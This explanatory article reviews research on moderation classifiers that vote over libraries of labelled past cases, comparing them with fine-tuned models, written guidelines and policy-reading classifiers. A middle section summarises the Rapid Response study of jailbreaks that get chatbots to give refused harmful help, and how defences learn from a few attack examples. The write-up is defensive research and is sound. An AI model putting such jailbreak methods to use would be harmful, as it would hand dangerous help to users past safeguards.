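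The moderators also worked from written rules. Experts drafted the exemptions, and moderators applied them to individual posts to produce the library's new labels. The library replaced the next step, in which engineers would retrain a model or rewrite its prompt, but not the written policy or the people who interpret it. The experiment can't show whether cases could work without a written rule, because every revised label was based on one.

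The library of labelled cases may also fail to capture some parts of a rule. For example, the exemption for individuals applies only if the description is factual. Two posts can make the same accusation in the same words even if only one is true. A moderator could check the facts, but the two posts would get the same verdict because they have the same embedding.

It is unclear whether Lu and colleagues also reset the thresholds after the policy change. They list this among the possible updates, but their procedure for a revised policy mentions only labels and reasons. Resetting them could matter quite a lot, because a case with an implied risk has a high threshold to prevent false alarms. If an exemption makes that case safe, that threshold limits its votes for Safe. In the example above, relabelling case 2 as Safe would add no vote, because its similarity is still below 0.90.

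Resetting the thresholds would also mean relabelling the 5,000 validation posts. Even then, there may be little data for each threshold. If each validation post retrieves 16 cases, the 40,000 cases are retrieved 80,000 times in total, an average of two times each. Unless the researchers also used less similar posts, many thresholds must be based on one or two comparisons.

### Where the accuracy comes from

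Most of CaseLaw's accuracy depends on NoteCap. Lu and colleagues compared three ways of preparing posts for the encoder, using 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts:

| What the encoder receives | Precision on unsafe posts | Recall on unsafe posts |
|---|---|---|
| The post's own content | 67.4 | 64.6 |
| An ordinary summary | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| NoteCap's structured summary | 87.7 | 85.2 |

Guessing would score 50% here, so voting on the original content is not very good. NoteCap adds about 20 points, far more than CaseLaw's lead over Class-RAG under the original policy. Only the updates are training-free, although Lu and colleagues describe the whole system that way. A platform that can't annotate 100,000 posts to train an extractor would probably get results closer to those in the middle row.

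Freezing NoteCap also limits which policies the library can express. The annotations describe a post's content and don't include its risk label, but NoteCap still selects passages by how relevant they seem to moderation risk. If the platform later restricts hidden advertising and NoteCap has left out a passing mention of a brand, relabelling can't restore it, and someone has to retrain NoteCap. The four exemptions are a relatively easy test of this limit, since they depend largely on tone, topic and whether a post generalises, which the summaries are designed to capture.

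A frozen extractor gives repeatable results. Lu and colleagues summarised each validation post five times and checked whether the five nearest cases changed. With NoteCap they never did. With GPT-6.1-sol, the best of three general-purpose models, they changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. This answers the complaint that a language model can give different verdicts on the same item, but it doesn't show that two differently worded posts with the same meaning get the same verdict. Users who want to evade moderation would be more likely to exploit differences between wordings than differences between repeated runs.

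In the same test, CaseLaw caught 94.9% of unsafe posts with a precision of 96.3%, counting all three risk levels as unsafe. These figures may be slightly too high because Lu and colleagues used the validation posts to set the thresholds. The mix of posts affects precision more. The published scores imply that only about a quarter of the posts were safe, and that the system flagged about 11% of those by mistake. If only one post in 100 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about 8% of the flags would be correct.

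Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for their design. Suppose a classifier can't distinguish between the posts in some group, and a share q of them violate the policy. Two posts drawn at random from the group have different labels with probability 2q(1 − q), the same expression as the error rate of a rule that copies one neighbour's label. Now suppose that retrieval divides the group into smaller clusters with violation rates pⱼ. Average disagreement within the clusters is then lower by

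2 Var(pⱼ)

where the variance gives each cluster a weight equal to its share of the group. For example, if half the posts in a group violate the policy and retrieval divides it into two equal clusters with rates of 80% and 20%, disagreement falls from 0.50 to 0.32.

The algebra is correct, but the argument assumes that the retrieved clusters subdivide the groups a trained classifier can distinguish. A fine-tuned model that reads the whole post may use distinctions that are missing from a summary. Only experiments can show which system makes finer distinctions, so the argument adds little to the experimental results.

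Once enough cases are retrieved, their number matters less than the summaries. Retrieving 16 cases instead of four raised precision on safe posts from 77% to 85% and recall from 76% to 88%. With 24 cases, both were 87%.

### Two further tests

Lu and colleagues also tried CaseLaw on CoPro, the collection of image prompts that Meta used for Class-RAG. They took 1,000 prompts from each of five categories: safe, sexual, hateful, violent and shocking. CaseLaw averaged 90.0% precision and 89.9% recall, and Class-RAG scored 84.8% on both. This test measured only accuracy under a fixed policy.

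CoPro probably suits a system that looks for similar cases. According to Liu and colleagues, it has 226,104 prompts, or roughly 300 per harmful concept, so the library could contain many prompts similar to a test prompt. Class-RAG's failure to recognise about 16% of the safe prompts is also odd, because in Meta's own experiment it separated safe from unsafe CoPro prompts almost perfectly. Sorting prompts into five categories is harder, but the difference still suggests that Lu and colleagues may have tested a weaker version of Class-RAG.

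The other test used Reddit comments from three communities, and CaseLaw again came first, with precision of 87% to 90% and recall of 90% to 92%. The comments come from a dataset that Cerulli, Cima and colleagues assembled to study how users react to moderation (*The Big Ban Theory*, 2026). Lu and colleagues say they used its existing labels, but the dataset records actions such as banning or quarantining a whole community, and its list of fields includes no verdict on individual comments. It is hard to give these scores much weight because it is unclear what the systems had to predict.

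### Which cases to keep

The paper's most practical results come from experiments in which Lu and colleagues varied the library's size, balance of labels and number of near-duplicates, and measured the average F1 score across the four risk levels.

The score rose with the size of the library, from 64.0 with 1,000 cases to 72.3 with 5,000, 78.4 with 20,000 and 83.8 with 40,000. The last doubling added more than five points, so more cases would probably improve the score further, if they are varied.

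The score fell from 83.8 to 69.5 when three-quarters of the 40,000 cases belonged to clusters of near-copies. This library did worse than the library of only 5,000 cases, even though it contained 17,240 distinct clusters. This is probably because near-copies fill many of the 16 places in a vote and crowd out other relevant cases. If their shared label is wrong, the vote also counts the same error several times.

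Lu and colleagues recommend keeping the number of cases per label roughly equal, because otherwise a label can win votes just by having more cases. When the most frequent label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the score fell to 69.3, and recall on the worst-recognised label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Platforms will have to balance their libraries deliberately, since most everyday posts are presumably safe and a library built from them will contain mostly safe cases.

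Relabelling can also upset the balance between labels. Suppose a library starts with 10,000 cases at each level, and a new exemption moves 4,000 of them from High-risk to Safe. The library then has 14,000 Safe cases and 6,000 High-risk ones, a ratio of more than two to one. In the experiments, scores fell by two points at a ratio of two to one and by about seven at four to one. Such an imbalance might partly explain why recall on High-risk posts fell after the policy change, although the paper doesn't report how many cases had each label after relabelling. An operator who loosens a policy may therefore need to find new High-risk cases as well as relabel the old ones.

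## Catching new kinds of harm from a few examples

To catch a new kind of harm, the operator needs new cases rather than new labels for existing ones, and may have only a few at first. How well those few work depends on what is new about the harm.

Sometimes a new harm differs from an old one only in its wording. A scammer who used to pose as a bank might now pose as a courier company, or write in slang. A good encoder places the new message near the old ones, so the classifier can catch many variations from one stored example.

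Other harms are familiar but rare. Ordinary training works poorly for these because a few dozen examples among a million barely change a model's weights. In a lookup, a single case can affect every item close to it. But if the library holds only two cases of the harm, three harmless neighbours outvote them in a plain vote with k = 5. Class-RAG avoids this by always fetching as many unsafe cases as safe ones.

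The hardest harms to catch are unlike anything in the library. The search still returns the nearest cases, but they resemble the new item only in ways that don't matter. Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, describe the same problem in systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. A question from outside the collection brings back weakly related text, and the model writes a fluent answer that the text doesn't support. They propose scoring how well the question fits the collection before the model answers, using the few directions in which the stored embeddings vary most.

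In moderation, requiring a minimum similarity to past examples would let the classifier abstain on unfamiliar items. But most unfamiliar items are harmless, so people would spend much of their time reviewing them unnecessarily. The check would also miss new harms that closely resemble safe cases, such as a recommendation of a betting site that looks like harmless recommendations of other websites.

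### Rapid Response: defences that learn from one example

A jailbreak is a way to get a chatbot to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a developer can block a new type of jailbreak after seeing a few successful examples. It tested prompts to chatbots, not the chatbots' replies. The harmful requests came from an existing list, and the jailbreaks changed only how they were asked, so this is mostly a test of new wording.

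The researchers used six types of jailbreak against three chatbots, each protected by Llama Guard 2, which screens prompts. They gave each defence as few as one example of each type, then measured how often two sets of new attacks succeeded. One set used the same types of jailbreak on different harmful requests. The other used altered versions of those types, as an attacker might after being blocked. They also counted how often each system refused harmless prompts.

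One example is very little to learn from, so a language model first wrote more. It summarised the technique in the example and applied it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts for each type. All five defences could use the results, and three of them bear directly on case libraries:

- The fine-tuned guard is Llama Guard 2 after one round of further training on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
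- The example-retrieving guard is Llama Guard 2 with its weights unchanged. The system stores the attacks in a library and shows the guard the five most similar ones with each new prompt.
- The embedding classifier uses logistic regression, which here draws a single flat boundary between the embeddings of attacks and those of harmless prompts. Once trained, it doesn't look up individual cases.

(The other two defences were a set of automatically written text patterns, and extra instructions added to the user's prompt.)

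Fine-tuning was clearly the most effective method. With one example of each type of attack, it cut the success rate by 99.6% (about 250-fold) on the same types and by 93.6% (about 16-fold) on altered versions. The text patterns cut the success rate more than 15-fold on the same types but were much less effective against altered attacks.

The paper's chart and written comparisons show that the retrieving guard and the embedding classifier both reduced successful attacks, but by less than fine-tuning did. The embedding classifier also lost more of its effect on altered attacks than the retrieving guard did. A plausible reason is that a language model can recognise a technique from examples even when the text looks different, while the classifier's result depends on which side of a fixed boundary the encoder places the altered text.

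The comparison put retrieval at somewhat of a disadvantage. Meta had fine-tuned Class-RAG's model to read retrieved cases, but Peng and colleagues gave the examples to a guard they had not trained for this. Their library also contained only attacks, so every prompt, even a harmless one, came with five attacks and no similar harmless prompt for comparison. Retrieval might have done much better with both kinds of example and a model trained to use them.

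Fine-tuning also had an advantage, because the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned guard's rate of mistaken refusals was probably low partly because the guard had adjusted to that collection.

Even so, the result weakens the main argument for case libraries, which is speed. The fine-tuning needed only 10,000 to 12,000 prompts, and a model wrote nearly all the attacks among them. If a developer can produce training data this easily, retraining is much less of an obstacle than Meta's paper suggests.

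### Could a library use generated examples too?

Without the generated examples, attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both test sets. With 1,000 generated attempts per type, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The generated examples also roughly halved the number of successful attacks on the text patterns and the embedding classifier.

An operator could fill a case library in the same way, but the examples would need more care. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, near-copies made CaseLaw considerably less accurate, so the generated cases would have to differ from one another. Someone would also have to check the labels. In one failure that Peng and colleagues show, the model was meant to request bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to make an emergency warning signal from household items. This harmless request would be labelled unsafe. One such mistake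 hardly matters among thousands of training examples, but in a case library it can determine how any similar request is classified.

This process starts only after somebody has noticed the new attack, and the experiment assumes that the developer can recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards from the chatbot's replies. Peng and colleagues point out that a quick repair is not enough when a single reply can cause serious damage. It works better when misuse takes many exchanges, or when attackers first try a technique on less dangerous requests.

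### What followed

Anthropic adopted the approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that initially covered only biological weapons. The company learns of jailbreaks by monitoring conversations, paying people who report them and watching public forums and black markets. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it then aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks, depending partly on how serious the threat is. One method it describes, generating many similar attacks and training a classifier on them, is the fine-tuning approach that performed best in the experiment.

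Meta gives the same estimate, days to weeks, for ordinary retraining, which Class-RAG was meant to avoid. Some of that time presumably goes on triage and testing, which an operator who edits a library should also do. The delay may be tolerable for this threat. Anthropic argues that developing such weapons takes a long time and that a chatbot could help mainly through repeated interactions, which is close to the condition Peng and colleagues set.

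*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) starts with a library of 50,000 harmful prompts and checks whether the four cases retrieved for a new jailbreak use the same technique. This check is probably worth running on any jailbreak library, because an encoder may match the subject of a request but miss the technique. *SafetyMem*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, combines a store of attack patterns with rules that the system refines after it misses an attack.

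### Roblox Sentinel: a rare harm in ordinary chat

The gaming platform Roblox uses a system called Sentinel to look for early signs of grooming, in which someone builds a child's trust to exploit them. This harm is familiar but very rare. Sentinel checks chat between users, about 6.1 billion messages a day. Roblox has run it since late 2024 and released the code in August 2025 (Roblox, 2025).

A single message is weak evidence of grooming. "Where are you from?" can be a step in it, but is usually an innocent question. Sentinel therefore scores each message and then looks for a pattern across a user's recent messages.

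It searches two libraries, which Roblox calls indexes. The harmful one contains about 13,000 samples, taken from conversations in which human moderators found clear violations. The harmless one comes from the chats of long-standing users with no record of safety violations. Roblox chose its own chat over a general collection of text so that the library would include the slang its players use. (In the company's announcement the harmless library is the "positive index", while in the code "positive" means harmful.)

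Sentinel compares each message's embedding with both libraries. Let Hᵢ be the similarity of message i to the closest harmful samples and Bᵢ its similarity to the closest harmless ones. According to the software's documentation, Roblox's *Sentinel*, the score is based on the ratio of the two, taken as a logarithm and cut off at zero:

sᵢ = max(0, log(Hᵢ / Bᵢ))

A message closer to the harmless samples scores 0. If Hᵢ is twice Bᵢ, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. Each message is compared with the two libraries separately, so harmless samples can't outweigh harmful ones just by being more numerous.

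Averaging a user's scores would hide a few worrying messages among hundreds of ordinary ones, so by default Sentinel calculates their skewness, which measures how lopsided a set of numbers is. With s̄ as the average score, the standard formula is

skewness = mean of (sᵢ − s̄)³ / [mean of (sᵢ − s̄)²]^(3/2)

Cubing the deviations keeps their sign and gives the largest ones the most weight, so a few high scores among many low ones produce a large positive value. The denominator removes the effect of scale.

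Roblox describes this measure as resistant to differences in how much people write. That is only partly true, as an invented example shows. Suppose every message scores either 0 or 0.7:

| Messages | Messages scoring 0.7 | Average score | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.035 | 4.1 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.035 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.070 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.350 | 0.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.002 | 19.9 |

Doubling the number of messages doesn't change the skewness if the share of suspicious ones stays the same. The skewness falls as that share rises, and reaches zero when half the messages are suspicious. It is highest for the talkative user, whose one match in 400 messages could easily be a false alarm.

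Real scores vary more than this, and Sentinel looks only at recent messages, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. Roblox also says that a strong overall match with harmful communication can trigger a review, which should catch users like the one in the fourth row. The software offers other ways to combine the scores, such as averaging the three highest. An operator should compare several of these methods on labelled conversations before relying on the default.

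### What Sentinel finds and what it ignores

In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. At 6.1 billion messages a day, that is roughly one report for every 900 million messages. Sentinel is useful at this scale with a library of only 13,000 harmful samples, which is impressive.

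Roblox attributed 35% of the cases it detected in that period to Sentinel's early detection. The company later put the figure at nearly 70%, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. Both figures are shares of the cases Roblox found by any means. They don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many cases Roblox missed.

Roblox deliberately favours recall over precision. InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* (2025) explains that people then have to examine every suspicious case. At Roblox, these reviewers are trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents. The company hasn't said how many flags they review for each report. The same settings would work much less well in a system that blocks messages automatically, since nobody would catch the false alarms.

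The analysts' decisions also feed back into the libraries, which helps Sentinel keep up with changes in how offenders write. But the harmful library could grow mainly around patterns that Sentinel already finds. Cases from other sources, such as user reports, would counteract this, and they matter more as Sentinel's share of detections rises.

Roblox says Sentinel can spot evolving threats that don't exactly match earlier ones, which is plausible for new wording. But Sentinel discards any message that is close to neither library, instead of abstaining and sending it to a person. An approach unlike anything in the harmful library would therefore add nothing to a user's score. Roblox has little choice with this much chat, because sending even one message in 10,000 to a person for being unfamiliar would mean 610,000 reviews a day.

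Other platforms can use the software, but they have to supply their own examples. ROOST, an organisation that distributes open-source safety tools, says that teams fill the two libraries with messages from their own platforms. A new platform with no past violations therefore starts without a library of harmful messages. Version 2.0 adds tools for testing the system on labelled data and for showing reviewers why it flagged a user.

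### New violations in Google's advertisements

Google's advertising system, which can act on a new pattern of violations within days, has a language model read the retrieved examples. Li and colleagues report that the system recognises known violations and generalises to new ones better than traditional models, including those that compare items directly with stored examples. If so, having a language model read the examples works better than taking a simple vote of their labels, at least for advertisements. But the abstract gives no accuracy figures, so readers can't tell from it how large the advantage is or how many legitimate advertisements the system blocks.

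An operator may also know what a harm will look like before having any examples of it. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier Google system that works from written descriptions of forbidden images. Its encoder gives text and images comparable embeddings, so the system can match an advertisement's image to a description without many labelled images. This fills part of the gap that similarity search leaves, since people can describe a harm they have only imagined, but it doesn't help with harms that nobody has thought of.

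### How much retrieval misses

RAG-Safe suggests that retrieval can miss many harmful items even when the harm is not especially new. When Salinas-Medina and Liu kept reworded copies of the test items out of the training data, conventional retrieval systems had a recall of 0.44, so they missed 56 of every 100 harmful items.

RAG-Safe adds paraphrased examples close to the boundary between harmful and harmless, uses a more varied set of retrieval methods, and sets the thresholds to favour recall. These changes raised recall to about 0.56, but accuracy stayed at about 0.66, so false alarms must have increased too. If half of the test items were harmful, for example, the share of harmless items flagged by mistake would have doubled from 12% to 24%.

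A classifier without retrieval behaved similarly, and Salinas-Medina and Liu conclude that the gains are not specific to one architecture. The test set was small, and they are uncertain whether the results would carry over to other kinds of content or to users who try to evade detection. Still, missing 44 items in every 100 is a poor result for a system designed to miss as few as possible.

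## Past decisions against written guidelines: the case law grounding experiments

The experiments with Class-RAG, CaseLaw and Rapid Response mostly compared case libraries with trained classifiers. Chen and Zhang instead compared case libraries with written policies, once with people making the decisions and once with a language model. All the items were Reddit comments and other social media posts, not AI outputs.

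### From retrieved cases to a verdict

In case law grounding, the system retrieves the 15 most similar past cases, a person marks which of them apply as precedents, and software derives the verdict from the precedents' labels. For decisions to keep or remove a comment, the verdict is the majority label.

Suppose a comment invites people to join a chat server for a video game. Six of the 15 retrieved cases are similar invitations, and moderators removed five of them. The other nine only discuss the same game, and moderators kept them all. A plain vote across all 15 cases would keep the new comment by ten to five. If the person marks only the invitations as precedents, the vote is five to one to remove it.

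In the automated version, a language model selects the precedents. For each retrieved case, it gets a separate prompt containing the new item, the old case and the old label, and answers whether the case is a precedent. It doesn't see its answers about the other cases. Because the prompt includes the old label, a model that already leans towards a verdict on the new item could pick the cases that support it.

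For comparison, other participants read a list of written guidelines, ticked the ones that seemed relevant and gave a verdict. The model got the guidelines and the item in a single prompt. The case method used about 15 times as many prompts per item and gave people much more to read.

### Five groups and their guidelines

Chen and Zhang recruited 95 participants. The 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments in a community they frequented:

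- r/Coronavirus, for discussion of the pandemic based on science
- r/Games, for video games and the games industry
- r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

The correct answer was whatever the community's moderators had actually done with the comment, and the guidelines were the community's published rules.

The other 60 participants were crowd workers who rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. All had often seen toxic posts, but only one of the two groups had also been the target of such posts. Here the correct answer was the average rating that earlier raters with the same background had given, rounded to a whole number. Both groups worked from the same guidelines, which Chen and Zhang adapted from the instructions for those earlier raters.

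The researchers drew a random tenth of each dataset for the case library and another tenth for testing. People judged only a small part of this, in batches of ten items: three batches for r/AmItheAsshole, two for r/Games and one for r/Coronavirus. The researchers aimed to have three people judge each batch with each method.

### Cases beat guidelines in four groups

The table shows accuracy in percent and the gain from using cases in percentage points.

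| Group | People with guidelines | People with cases | Gain for people | Gain for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters, not targeted | 56.0 | 72.1 | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity raters, targeted | 29.3 | 49.0 | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 66.7 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 73.3 | 89.3 | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 68.9 | 72.2 | 3.3 | 10.6 |

(The accuracies come from a longer draft of the paper. For the toxicity raters they imply gains that differ from the published ones by 0.6 points.)

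The gains are statistically significant for both people and the model in every group except r/AmItheAsshole. They are large, but the samples of human decisions are tiny. If three people judged the r/Coronavirus batch with each method as planned, the 23-point gain there means 27 correct verdicts out of 30 instead of 20. With five comparisons, a strict correction for multiple testing would require p-values below 0.01. Three of the model's results meet that threshold, but none of the results for people clearly does (the lowest is 0.010). All ten differences are in the same direction, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

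The draft also reports a larger run, in which the model judged far more items than the participants did. This run added a sixth group, toxicity raters who had not often seen toxic posts and had not been targeted. Cases did better than written guidelines in all six groups, by about 9 to 30 points, and every difference was significant. The model's unclear result on r/AmItheAsshole may therefore have been due to too few items.

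The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Newer models may follow written guidelines better, which would narrow the gap.

Cases also made people in the Reddit communities agree with each other more. Chen and Zhang measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.74 with cases and 0.14 with guidelines on r/Games, 0.49 and 0.07 on r/Coronavirus, and 0.61 and 0.35 on r/AmItheAsshole. Cases had no consistent effect on agreement among the toxicity raters. Some of the improvement is automatic, because everyone chooses from the same 15 cases. If all the participants marked every case as a precedent, they would agree perfectly without considering any of them.

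### How much does selection add?

Chen and Zhang also calculated what a plain vote of the retrieved cases would have decided, and its accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of case law grounding, whether people or the model selected the cases. Most of the advantage over guidelines therefore seems to come from the retrieved labels, and a system that simply counts them might do about as well with much less work. Selection seemed to help where retrieval brought in poor cases, such as at k = 3 on r/Coronavirus, but this was rare.

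It looked more useful in the study's first version, from 2023, for which Chen and Zhang deliberately picked items that a plain vote often gets wrong. They recruited 156 crowd workers for two tasks, moderating Reddit comments and judging who was at fault in stories from r/AmItheAsshole. For each task they chose 48 items on which the vote was right no more than half the time, with either one neighbour or ten.

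On the comments, people who selected precedents were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for people with guidelines. On the stories, the figures were 59.2% and 49.6%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with guidelines did no better than chance on these hard items. Selecting precedents was about ten percentage points more accurate than the plain vote.

Part of that lead over the vote may be luck, because Chen and Zhang counted a five-to-five tie among ten neighbours as an error. A person who ignores just one of those neighbours breaks the tie and will be right about half the time by chance. Still, the two experiments together suggest that it is sensible to let a vote settle the items whose neighbours mostly agree and have a person select precedents only when the neighbours are split.

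### How many cases to retrieve

Chen and Zhang estimated the effect of retrieving fewer cases by taking the participants' choices among all 15 and ignoring any outside the nearest k, for k = 1, 3, 5 and 10. Results never differed significantly between neighbouring values of k. Accuracy levelled off at about k = 3 for the toxicity raters who had not been targeted and k = 5 for r/Coronavirus, but on r/Games it was still rising at k = 10.

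According to the draft, accuracy for the targeted raters fell once k exceeded one. The posts and retrieved cases were the same for both groups of raters, and only the labels differed. The best k evidently depends on how the verdicts are distributed as well as on how densely the cases are packed, so an operator who relabels a library might have to choose k again.

Chen and Zhang recommend a fairly large k, partly because nobody can measure the effect of k in practice without known answers. That seems too pessimistic, because an operator with a library already has labelled cases and can hold some back to test different values of k.

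### Precedents that bind and precedents that only advise

In the standard method, the precedents are binding. But seeing relevant examples might be enough to help people decide well, even if they don't have to follow them. To test this, Chen and Zhang had participants mark the precedents and then give their own verdict, which could contradict the cases they had just chosen.

In four groups, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people with guidelines. Only verdicts under binding precedents were more accurate. In the 2023 experiment, free verdicts were right 53.7% of the time on the stories and 47.9% on the comments, roughly the same as with guidelines. On r/AmItheAsshole in the later study, however, free verdicts were significantly more accurate than those with guidelines, by 20 points, while binding precedents gained only 3.3 points.

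Chen and Zhang conclude that binding matters because it keeps people's own opinions out of the verdict. The statistics support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests, because the published tests compare each version with the guidelines, not with the other version. One version's result can be significant and the other's not, even when the two hardly differ. In the draft, Chen and Zhang say that on r/Games the free verdicts could match the binding ones at a suitable k.

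The whole pattern also has a simpler explanation. Binding replaces the participant's judgement with the stored labels, which come from the same moderators or kind of raters who supplied the correct answers. It therefore raises the score wherever those labels predict the answers better than the participant does. On r/AmItheAsshole, the participants apparently predicted the answers better than the labels did. They were right about 89% of the time when they judged freely and 72% when they were bound by the precedents. Chen and Zhang suspect that the community's unusual results have something to do with its leniency, as its moderators tended to let ambiguous material stand.

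If this is right, an operator should bind people who don't know the policy well, such as new crowd workers, and give experienced reviewers more freedom. Binding is also riskier just after a policy change, when some labels are out of date and someone who isn't bound might notice. The experiment doesn't show whether a language model would benefit from the same freedom, because the 15 cases didn't fit into one prompt for the model Chen and Zhang used.

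### Predicting past practice or applying a policy

The biggest limitation is that the precedents and the correct answers come from the same group. On Reddit, both are past decisions by the same community's moderators. In the toxicity task, both are ratings by people with the same background. The test therefore measures which method better predicts the group's past decisions, and it can't show which method better carries out a policy the group has just adopted.

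Suppose a community has always let people advertise their own chat servers, and then bans it. One person follows the old cases and keeps a new advertisement, while another follows the new rule and removes it. In these experiments the correct answers come from old verdicts, so the first person would be right. The second would be right if the answers came from whoever wrote the ban.

The experiment also avoided this situation by design. Chen and Zhang checked archived copies of the communities' rules to make sure nothing important had changed during the period the comments came from, so the old cases were never out of date. This was reasonable for their purpose, since they wanted to know how well each method captures a community's norms.

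The guidelines were also at a disadvantage in the toxicity task. The two groups of raters had different correct answers for the same posts but received identical guidelines, so even someone who followed the text perfectly could not match both groups. The cases included each group's own ratings. On Reddit, moderators often apply criteria that they never wrote down, and Chen and Zhang acknowledge that guidelines sometimes express ideals more than practice. The 16-point gap between cases and guidelines may therefore partly reflect how far the moderators had departed from their own rules. This favours cases if the operator wants to preserve what moderators do, but a library of mistaken decisions will repeat the mistakes and still score well, because the score measures agreement with the moderators.

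Past verdicts are also noisy labels. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities that publish their logs. In about one in seven cases, at least two moderators, some of them bots, took opposing actions. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because a whole conversation was under review, so the verdicts on them may have had little to do with their text. Chen and Zhang's labels may be cleaner, because the communities in *The Gray Area* were mostly political or controversial, while Chen and Zhang took their comments from a dataset focused on violations of community norms. Even so, some apparent errors could be sound verdicts that the last moderator happened to disagree with.

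In a fairer test of a new policy, the people who wrote it would label a fresh set of items. Some participants would then get the written policy, and others would get a library relabelled to fit it. The comparison should count the work of relabelling. The CaseLaw experiment relabelled a library in this way, but it had no comparison group working from the written exemptions.

### Using both

Chen and Zhang see rules and cases as complements. Newcomers can learn what a community values from a short set of rules, and cases show how to apply those values where the rules are unclear. Some of the Reddit communities already combine the two informally by putting examples in their rules. A project page at the University of Washington, where the two researchers did this work, makes a similar argument about policies for AI. For example, an instruction to be harmless doesn't specify what harmless means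 for a chatbot that people use for therapy.

They also suggest using cases while a policy is still being written. The policy's writers could look for real cases on which people disagree, or invent some that fall between two guidelines, and ask the community to decide them. The answers could lead to a clearer rule or become binding precedents themselves. This would probably improve coverage, because everyday decisions mostly concern common situations and leave much of the policy untested.

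*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested guidelines and cases together, which Chen and Zhang's experiments never did. It used two models that read text but return only a choice or a score. The models had to identify the exact rule that a post broke, if any. Adding five similar past cases to the full rules raised the accuracy of one model, Jev, from 52.7% to 65.1% on comments from six large Reddit communities, and from 29.4% to 51.6% on sentences labelled under Facebook's hate speech policy. The other model, Laya, improved from 6.2% to 15.5% on the Facebook policy but got slightly worse on the Reddit comments.

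Jev did even better on the Reddit comments with cases and no rules, at 72.5%, but the comparison isn't fair because the model had to choose only among the rules that the retrieved cases had broken, which made the question easier. On a broader set of Reddit communities, cases alone again had higher overall accuracy than cases with the full rules, 58.3% against 53.6%. However, with cases alone Jev named the right rule for only 26.5% of the violations, compared with 43.9% when it had both, and got most of its score by recognising harmless comments. A model that always answered that no rule was broken would have scored 50%. For an operator who needs to catch violations and explain them to users, cases with rules were clearly better, despite the lower overall accuracy.

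## Classifiers that read the written policy

In their experiments, Chen and Zhang gave written guidelines to GPT-4 Turbo, which has no special training in moderation. Developers have since trained models to apply whatever policy an operator supplies, and these classifiers are the strongest alternative to a case library. If such a model follows the text faithfully, the operator can change the policy by editing a sentence and has no stored verdicts to update.

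### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes that anyone can download. The model takes a policy and the content to classify, which can be a user's message, a chatbot's reply or a whole conversation (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict.

The approach comes from OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it on labelling tasks and rewarded it when its labels matched those of human experts. When the company launches a new product, it often starts with a strict policy and revises the text as it learns about the real risks. OpenAI says this takes less time than retraining a classifier, but gives no figure.

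OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the first, the model receives several policies at once. The other two use OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Right under every policy | 2022 dataset (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
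| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

An item counts as correct in the first column only if the model labels it correctly under all the policies, so a low score there can go with high accuracy on each policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If there were ten and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each. None of the three tests involves changing a policy and checking whether the model's verdicts change to match.

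OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and takes a lot of computing to run. The computing goes mainly to reasoning. According to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, the smaller model has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion at a time, fewer than the 8 billion in Class-RAG's model. But Class-RAG produces a single token, while gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before answering. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all the computing.

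To save time and money, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about biology or self-harm, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. If an edit extends the policy to content that the small classifiers don't pass on, someone still has to retrain them before the edit takes effect.

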